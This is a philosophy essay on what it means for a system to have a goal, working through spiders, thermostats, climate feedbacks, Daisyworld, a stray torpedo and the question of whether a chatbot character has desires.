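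Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), gave spiders a winding walkway and, in half the trials with prey, a direct causeway as well. When there was no causeway, 38 of 60 spiders started along the walkway, compared with 11 of 60 when there was one; the other 49 took the causeway. None of the 49 spiders shown pieces of dead leaf instead of prey chose the walkway. The experimenters counted only trials in which the spider had spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the scene.

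These results don't refute the scanning rule. It may still explain how the spider picks a route from the tower, and a spider that sees no prey has nothing to scan away from. But the rule doesn't explain how the spider keeps to its choice after climbing down. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (2023) concludes that the spider holds a plan of action in working memory. That plan could be as simple as remembering where the walkway begins, since the spider could follow it from there.

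The spider also seems to remember what it is hunting. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds just as the spider was ready to attack. Fewer spiders leapt if the shutter then opened on a different species or on prey of a different colour. Turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. Defenders of inner representations have in mind something like a record of the prey that lasts while the prey is hidden and affects whether the spider attacks.

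So Okasha is probably wrong to say that the spider does no planning, though the people who first credited it with sudden insight seem to have been wrong too. An animal can choose its route by a simple rule and still have a goal, as a person can when finding the way out of a maze. Observers who try hard not to project goals can overlook real ones.

*Portia* may also be a borderline case. Okasha allows that there may be no sharp line between real goals and as-if ones, as Dennett holds, but points out that there can still be clear cases of each.

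### Goals as a figure of speech

Some goal ascriptions are clearly not literal. Evolutionary biologists may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this. The biologists are treating the behaviour's evolved function as if it were the bee's goal.

This looks like projection, but Okasha argues that it is useful only when an organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own reproductive success. Some organisms partly lack this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm carrying a Y chromosome. This leaves them with far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly but helps the variant spread. A biologist who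 asked what the fly was trying to achieve would look for a benefit to the fly and miss the benefit to the variant.

An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of what the ant does, such as foraging, still fits an animal trying to survive and reproduce, but the climb does not. Biologists choose to describe the ant as trying to do something, but whether that description helps them understand its behaviour depends on the ant and the fluke inside it.

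## How thermostats, climates and artefacts are classified

Thermostats, climates and torpedoes have no obvious interests, whereas even an ant with a fluke inside it has some interest in staying alive. Philosophers' accounts of goals disagree more sharply about these systems than about animals.

In the table below, "derived" means a derived purpose. Daisyworld is an imaginary planet whose flowers keep its temperature stable. The stray torpedo reliably chases ships its makers never meant it to hit.

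| Account | Thermostat in use | Thermostat in an empty house | Thermostat assembled by chance | Planet radiating heat; water cycle | Rock weathering | Daisyworld | Stray torpedo | Chatbot character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with a detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely | Barely | Yes: the loudest ship | In some conversations |
| Persistence and plasticity by degrees, including Tugby's directed powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Yes: the loudest ship | In some conversations |
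| Inner representation | If a setting is a representation | If a setting is a representation | If a setting is a representation | No | No | No | If its circuits represent a sound | Disputed |
| Selection or design | Derived | Derived | No | No | No | Only the daisies | Derived: enemy ships | Derived |
| Self-maintenance with regulation | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Bennett's unity condition | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Often |
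| Benefit (Bedau) | Yes | Only if past intentions count | No | Only if any benefit is enough | Only if any benefit is enough | Only if any benefit is enough | Only if past intentions count | Depends on makers and users |

### Three thermostats

A common kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends, and at a certain temperature it breaks the circuit that runs the heater. Turning the dial changes how far the strip has to bend. Suppose one such thermostat holds a family's living room at 20 degrees. Another does the same in a house whose owner has died without heirs and left the heating on. A third formed by chance, like the woodpecker without a past, and runs a heater in a cave that nobody will ever visit.

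The three devices respond in the same way to a draught or a warm lamp, so any account based only on present behaviour or mechanism has to treat them alike. Tugby says the metal strip's function is to gauge temperature. If thermostats have goals, on Tugby's theory the strip in the cave has this function too.

Suppose corrosion stiffens the strips in all three thermostats, so that each space settles at 23 degrees with the dial at 20. The family's thermostat is now out of adjustment. A repairer would say the same of the one in the empty house, although nobody is there to feel too warm. It is hard to see what has gone wrong with the one in the cave, because the mark that looks like "20" is an accident, and a strip that breaks the circuit at 23 degrees is no worse than one that breaks it at 20. As with the miscalibrated thermostat, the mechanism doesn't determine which temperature is correct.

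The thermostat in the empty house once served two people's purposes. The manufacturer made it to hold whatever temperature its user chose, and the owner chose 20 degrees. The manufacturer's purpose is part of the device's history, so it survives the owner's death, just as a can opener in a landfill is still for opening cans. Choosing 20 is more like using a rock as a paperweight, and that kind of purpose seems to lapse when the user is gone. If so, the thermostat is still for holding the temperature on its dial, but there is no longer any reason for the dial to be at 20.

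Bedau gives three objections to the proposal that a system has a goal only while a person takes an interest in what it does, which would apply to thermostats too. First, the proposal implies that there would be no goals if there were no people. Second, it implies that living things nobody has discovered, which surely exist, have no goals. Third, a person may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl without giving the marble a goal. The first two objections are convincing for animals but much weaker for thermostats, since a device that only ever served people could well lose its purpose once there are no people left.

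On self-maintenance accounts, a thermostat has no goal, because it never makes or replaces any of its parts. This is true even when it helps to keep itself in working order, as it does in an empty house in a hard winter, when the heating keeps the pipes from bursting and flooding the wiring.

The thermostat in the cave regulates temperature just as well as the other two do. Anyone who denies that it has a goal must therefore accept that regulating temperature isn't enough to have a goal, and that the family's thermostat has one only because of the family or the manufacturer.

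### How a planet keeps its temperature

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface. It emits about the same amount as infrared radiation, and emits more when it is warmer. A perfect radiator emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 240 watts, T is 255 kelvin, or −18 degrees Celsius. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases hold back outgoing heat.

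Near 255 kelvin, each degree of warming adds about 3.8 watts to Earth's output. If the sun became 1% brighter and nothing else changed, Earth would absorb another 2.4 watts and warm by about 0.6 degrees before the flows balanced again.

A brick lying in the sun steadies its temperature in the same way. Neither the brick nor the planet has a set value. Each settles at the temperature where heat flowing in balances heat flowing out, so each is warmer under a brighter sun. Neither has a sensor, because its temperature directly drives the outward flow, as in the room that a tank of water warms. Like light, neither can make a mistake. If a planet warmed and gave off no more heat than before, physicists would look for a cause, such as an increase in greenhouse gases.

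The weathering of rock is a less obvious case. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, becomes slightly acidic and breaks down rock on land. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where much of the carbon ends up in limestone. Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air. In 1981, James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting proposed that this cycle stabilises the climate. Warmth speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide faster, weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. The cycle works very slowly, because volcanoes release very roughly 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while the oceans and air hold about 40,000 billion tonnes. Replacing that stock takes around 400,000 years.

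Weathering has no set value either. Suppose, for simplicity, that each degree of warming speeds it up by 10%, and that volcanoes double their output. Carbon dioxide builds up until weathering has doubled too, which takes about 7 degrees of warming. The planet then stays 7 degrees warmer for as long as volcanic output stays doubled. The heated room also settled at different temperatures in different weather, but its heater was responding to the shortfall from 20, while nothing in the climate system responds to a shortfall from a particular temperature.

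Weathering does, however, have something like a sensor. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air controls how easily heat escapes, without supplying any of the heat, and the warmth of the rock affects the amount of carbon dioxide. This is enough for a detector under the feedback theory, as it was for the log lodged in the outlet of a pond. Anyone who thinks feedback is enough for a goal should therefore ascribe one to weathering.

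It is less clear what would count as failure. When mountains rise, they expose fresh rock that weathers quickly, and the planet can cool even though it wasn't unusually warm before. This resembles the thermostat's error when a lamp warmed it, but it is an error only if weathering is supposed to track the planet's warmth, and nothing makes that so. Geologists think that ice reached the tropics at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. With ice over the land, weathering almost stopped, and carbon dioxide from volcanoes built up until the ice melted. The return to warmth shows strong persistence, but the freeze was a failure only if a mild climate was already the planet's goal.

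Heat radiation and rock weathering both help to keep Earth habitable, which is good for everything that lives here. If any benefit were enough for a goal, both processes would have one. But they would also happen on a planet where nothing had ever lived. A defender of the benefit view therefore needs to require that a process happens *because* it is beneficial, or at least that somebody intended the benefit.

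*The Teleological Feedback* (Turner, 2020) describes a process that would meet this requirement. Turner says that most feedbacks in the climate system amplify changes. For example, melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight and cause more warming. Turner reserves the word "teleological" for a feedback that people would have to create on purpose, by cutting greenhouse gas emissions in response to warming. Governments that agree to keep warming below 2 degrees have a set value, can compare measured temperatures with it, and fail if warming reaches it. The goal belongs to the people, who are trying to control the climate.

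### Gaia and Daisyworld

In 1972 James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis. Roughly, it holds that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth and keep them fit for life. *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008) recounts an early criticism from the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins that organisms would need foresight or planning to do this.

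Natural selection often explains how things without foresight come to behave as if they had it. Mammals, for example, keep their blood warm because ancestors that did so left more young than their rivals. But natural selection is hard to apply to Earth, which has no young and no rivals. Selection among the organisms on Earth doesn't obviously help either, because a plant that used energy to cool the planet would benefit its competitors as much as itself.

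Lovelock's answer was an imaginary planet called Daisyworld, which Watson and Lovelock (1983) describe in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. Only black daisies and white daisies grow there. Let B and W be the fractions of the planet that they cover and x the fraction that is bare. All the ground is fertile, so

x = 1 − B − W

dB/dt = B(xβ_B − γ)

dW/dt = W(xβ_W − γ)

Here γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3, and β is the growth rate, which depends on the temperature T where the daisies are:

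β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Daisies grow fastest at 22.5 degrees and not at all at 5 or 40. Black daisies reflect a quarter of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground half and white daisies three quarters, so the planet as a whole reflects a fraction

A = 0.25B + 0.5x + 0.75W

Its average temperature, Te, comes from balancing the sunlight it absorbs against the heat it radiates:

σ(Te + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

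S is 917 watts per square metre, and L is the brightness of the sun, which is the quantity that Watson and Lovelock vary. Finally, dark patches are warmer than pale ones:

T_B = Te + 20(A − 0.25)

T_W = Te + 20(A − 0.75)

When both colours survive and their areas have stopped changing, xβ must equal γ for each, so they must be growing at the same rate. The last two equations make black daisies 10 degrees warmer than white ones. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5, so the only way for two patches 10 degrees apart to grow equally fast is for one to be at 27.5 and the other at 17.5. These local temperatures are the same however bright the sun is. Daisies then cover about 67% of the planet, and its average temperature works out as

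Te = 22.5 + 5(B − W)

A brighter sun favours white daisies, which stay cooler, and as they replace black ones the average temperature falls. With these values, both colours survive when L is between 0.74 and 1.36. Below that range there are no white daisies, and above it there are no black ones. From the bottom of the range to the top, the sun becomes 84% brighter and the planet cools from 25.9 to 19.1 degrees. Without daisies, it would warm from 5 to 51 degrees.

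The regulation has limits. Above L = 1.36 only white daisies remain, and the planet warms as the sun brightens further. At about L = 1.56 they die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31 degrees to 62. Dimming the sun slightly doesn't bring them back, because scattered seeds can't grow on the hot, bare ground until L has fallen to about 1.22. Even at L = 1.4, where the planet with its daisies is at about 21 degrees, a disease that killed nearly all of them would leave it at 53 for good, just as a marble knocked out of its bowl doesn't roll back in.

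Watson and Lovelock's Daisyworld model is a reply to the objection that organisms would need foresight to regulate a planet's climate. A white daisy's colour keeps it cool in hot conditions, and cools the planet as a side effect. The regulation depends on local differences in temperature. If heat spread evenly over the planet, black and white daisies would always grow at the same rate, and their ratio would never change. The model shows that regulation *can* arise without foresight, not that life will regulate any planet it inhabits. Watson and Lovelock claim no more than this, and they call the step from Daisyworld to Earth tenuous.

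Watson and Lovelock point out that the system contains no physically real reference temperature. The 22.5 degrees at which daisies grow best resembles a set value, because if they grew best at 30 degrees instead, the planet would stay close to 30, much as a room's temperature follows the thermostat's dial. But no part of the system compares the planet's temperature with 22.5. A daisy's growth rate couldn't serve as this comparison, because it is the same at 17.5 degrees as at 27.5, so it doesn't show whether the planet is too cold or too hot.

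Lenton and Lovelock (2001) report that organisms in later versions of the model can also adapt to their conditions, which lets life persist over a wider range of sunlight. If the best temperature for growth can drift towards the current temperature, it is even harder to treat as a target, because the daisies are adjusting to the planet's temperature as well as changing it.

In another version, Watson and Lovelock reversed part of the feedback. White clouds form over the black daisies, so black daisies now cool the planet. The white daisies die out, but the black ones still stabilise the temperature. Whether daisies warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach conditions in which more daisies mean slower growth, and the temperature settles there. A thermostat wired backwards, by contrast, would overheat a room. Its wiring can be wrong because the heater is supposed to come on when the room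 is cold, whereas the parts of Daisyworld are not supposed to be arranged in any particular way.

Daisyworld is a harder case for accounts based on self-maintenance. The daisies keep the planet at a temperature that in turn keeps them alive. Unlike a hurricane, the system also changes in a way that counters a threat, since white daisies spread as the sun brightens. A defender of these accounts could still exclude Daisyworld by appealing to Bich's requirement of regulatory control, because no part of the system controls the mix of daisies. The mix results only from some daisies growing faster than others.

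The model therefore shows regulation but not a goal. Each daisy may have goals, in whatever sense plants do, and a daisy that withers has fared badly. But a planet whose daisies have all died has only changed from one steady state to another. Describing the planet as trying to stay near 22.5 degrees would also lead to worse predictions than using the equations. On that description, the temperature should hold still or rise slightly under a brighter sun, but it falls.

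### Water and rock cycles

Tugby suggests the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed systems. Both correct for disturbances. The air holds enough water to cover the planet to a depth of about 25 millimetres, and about a metre of rain and snow falls each year, so the water in the air is replaced roughly every nine days. If evaporation increases, the air becomes wetter and more rain falls until the flows match again. Rock behaves similarly over a much longer time, since high, steep mountains wear down faster than low hills.

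But a warm brick settles in the same way, with an outflow that grows as the stock grows. It is also hard to say what the goal would be, because a cycle has no final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the same reason for denying that a clock has a purpose of its own. The goal could perhaps be a steady amount of water in the air, or the circulation itself, but nothing about the water favours one over the other.

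Tugby's theory of functions makes the suggestion harder to accept. If the water cycle has the goal of keeping water moving, then clouds contribute to it and have the function of returning water to the ground. The many clouds that evaporate without raining would then be malfunctioning, but meteorologists don't regard them as defective. Tugby could reply that only clouds in general have the function, not any single cloud. Still, if we ascribe a goal wherever flows balance, we will have to ascribe many functions that no scientist has any use for.

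### A torpedo that departs from its design

In the Second World War, German submarine crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing an acoustic torpedo, in case it turned back towards the sound of their own propellers. A torpedo that turned back would have been following the submarine in the same way it was built to follow other targets.

Suppose engineers build a torpedo to sink enemy warships, but fishing boats are louder at the pitch it detects. Whenever both are in range, it turns away from the warship and follows the fishing boat through every change of course until it hits. Sinking fishing boats is neither the engineers' goal nor the navy's, so one could conclude that the goal must be the torpedo's own.

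On feedback accounts this is nearly right, although the goal would be the loudest sound rather than fishing boats, since the torpedo would turn just as readily towards a loudspeaker. On design accounts its goal is still to sink warships, and it fails every time. The fishermen need the feedback description to predict where the torpedo will go next, and relying on its makers' intentions would put them in danger. The engineers need the design description because they can't tell whether the torpedo works by watching it unless they know what it is for.

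The torpedo fails Bennett's unity condition, as the thermostat does, because "it turns towards the loudest sound" is just as short as "it wants to reach the loudest ship" and gives the same predictions. Dennett's design stance doesn't help the fishermen predict what the torpedo will do, but they can do better by treating it as something that wants to reach the loudest ship.

A goal also isn't necessarily the torpedo's own just because nobody else has it. A car with badly aligned wheels pulls to the left, which nobody intended, and no one thinks going left is the car's goal. Unlike the car, the torpedo corrects its course, but the thermostat in the cave makes corrections too.

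The case for a goal of its own would be stronger if the torpedo followed the sound of fishing boats, switched to their wake when they cut their engines, waited outside harbours where they were moored, and ignored loudspeakers and warships throughout. We could not then describe its behaviour as a response to one kind of signal. The engineers would be rather like the parents in Basl and Sandler's example if the child they had raised to be a musician took up boxing instead. They could explain how the torpedo came to pursue fishing boats, but they couldn't claim the goal as their own. On accounts based on self-maintenance or benefit, even this torpedo would have no goal of its own, since it would gain nothing from its successes.

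### What a chatbot wants

Engineers have not built that torpedo, but chatbots already pursue outcomes in many unrelated ways. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Suppose a car dealer instructs one to play a salesman. A customer mentions the weather, a sick aunt and the price of bicycles, and each reply leads back to the car. The replies share no particular words, and the customer could have the same conversation in Portuguese, but all of them would help to sell a car. The chatbot therefore meets the unity condition far better than a thermostat does.

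The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman subtitled their 2025 paper, *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, an interpretationist guide. Keeling and Street (2026) cite it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* when they set out the interpretivist standard, which they use to argue that the salesman could have desires although the language model does not. They call such a person-like figure a *character* and treat it as existing in the conversation, not inside the model.

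They compare this to two people playing the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The bard's player can use the queen's wish to keep order at court to predict her next outburst. But someone who considers only what the players believe and want, including their wish to keep the game going, can predict the same outburst and also what happens when a player steps out of the role. Since the players' two minds explain everything that four minds would, the queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

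Keeling and Street argue that nothing plays the chatbot character in the way that the actor plays the queen. Several copies of a model, or different models, may produce parts of one conversation. They also cite early evidence that, outside user-assistant dialogues, a model trained to be an assistant behaves much like one without that training and has no unified psychology. They conclude that the model isn't an actor with its own desires.

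They also deny that the user supplies the character's mind. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck talks to a volleyball he names Wilson. The ball moves only when something pushes it, so assuming it has desires doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. If a second castaway joined Chuck, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see.

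The volleyball argument is convincing. The argument about the model has a gap, because an explanation that competes with the character's desires doesn't have to involve a mind. "The model continues the text as a car salesman would" is short, predicts much of what the chatbot will write, and also accounts for it dropping the role when a clever customer gets it to. Keeling and Street concede something like this for thin roles. If a user says only "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's function of predicting text may explain its pirate talk well enough. They think richer characters are different. But even if predicting what a car salesman would write requires thinking about what a car salesman wants, it doesn't follow that the character wants anything. Novelists also have to think about what their characters want, and those characters don't want anything.

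According to Keeling and Street, the philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the persisting character is an illusion, related to the one that makes people see goals in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles. A data centre in Vancouver may process one reply and another in Virginia the next, connected only by a written record of the conversation. Birch compares this to a doctor taking over a patient using notes. Keeling and Street reply that the change of doctor would not matter if the second had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, and that two copies of a model are alike in this way. Even less continuity may be enough for a single goal. A ship can keep heading for the same port through several changes of helmsman if each reads the log. But the goal then belongs to the captain or the owner, and in the chatbot's case the dealer seems to be the owner.

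In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also holds that users talk to something located in the conversation, not in the model or its hardware. But he ascribes only "quasi-desires" to it. A system has a quasi-desire if people can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it really wants anything. The term is useful for describing the salesman without settling the dispute. Interpretivists, though, would count a quasi-desire as a desire if ascribing it predicts the system's behaviour well enough.

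DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, takes this as a reason to reject interpretivism, arguing that the view ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, are less troubled, pointing out that on an interpretivist view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires. Neither response is a neutral test, since people who disagree about interpretivism will also disagree about which ascriptions are excessive.

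Other theories of desire don't easily exclude chatbots. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it surveys suggest that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires. Some of these theories identify a desire with a set of dispositions. An agent may well have these dispositions if they concern only behaviour and further thoughts, but if they include dispositions to have conscious experiences, whether the agent has them depends on whether it is conscious. Keeling and Street leave open whether their characters are conscious, and say that having beliefs and desires doesn't imply consciousness.

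The stability of the goals matters more. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and ask whether a chatbot's outputs are consistent enough to count as promoting goals. They do not find the evidence decisive. The question is hard to settle for the chatbot salesman, because it would sell bicycles just as readily if the dealer changed one line of its instructions. A human salesman would switch too, but because of a more lasting goal, such as earning a living. The chatbot's most lasting tendency may be to do what its instructions and users ask, as its developers trained it to do. If the chatbot has a goal of its own, this is a better candidate than selling cars.

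*Does anything matter to an LLM?* asks whether language models are agents that can succeed or fail. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between accounts that inflate what language models are and accounts that deflate it, with special attention to whether the models are agents. On the view of goals that Barandiaran developed with Rama, a failure is a thing's own only if it threatens an identity that the thing has to maintain. When a language model plays a car salesman and a customer leaves without buying, the dealer has lost a sale. The salesman character may write that it is sorry, but a model that was only continuing the text would write the same. The character has a consistent manner, which a long conversation may strengthen or wear away, but the computers that produce its replies run just as well whether or not it keeps that manner or sells the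 car.
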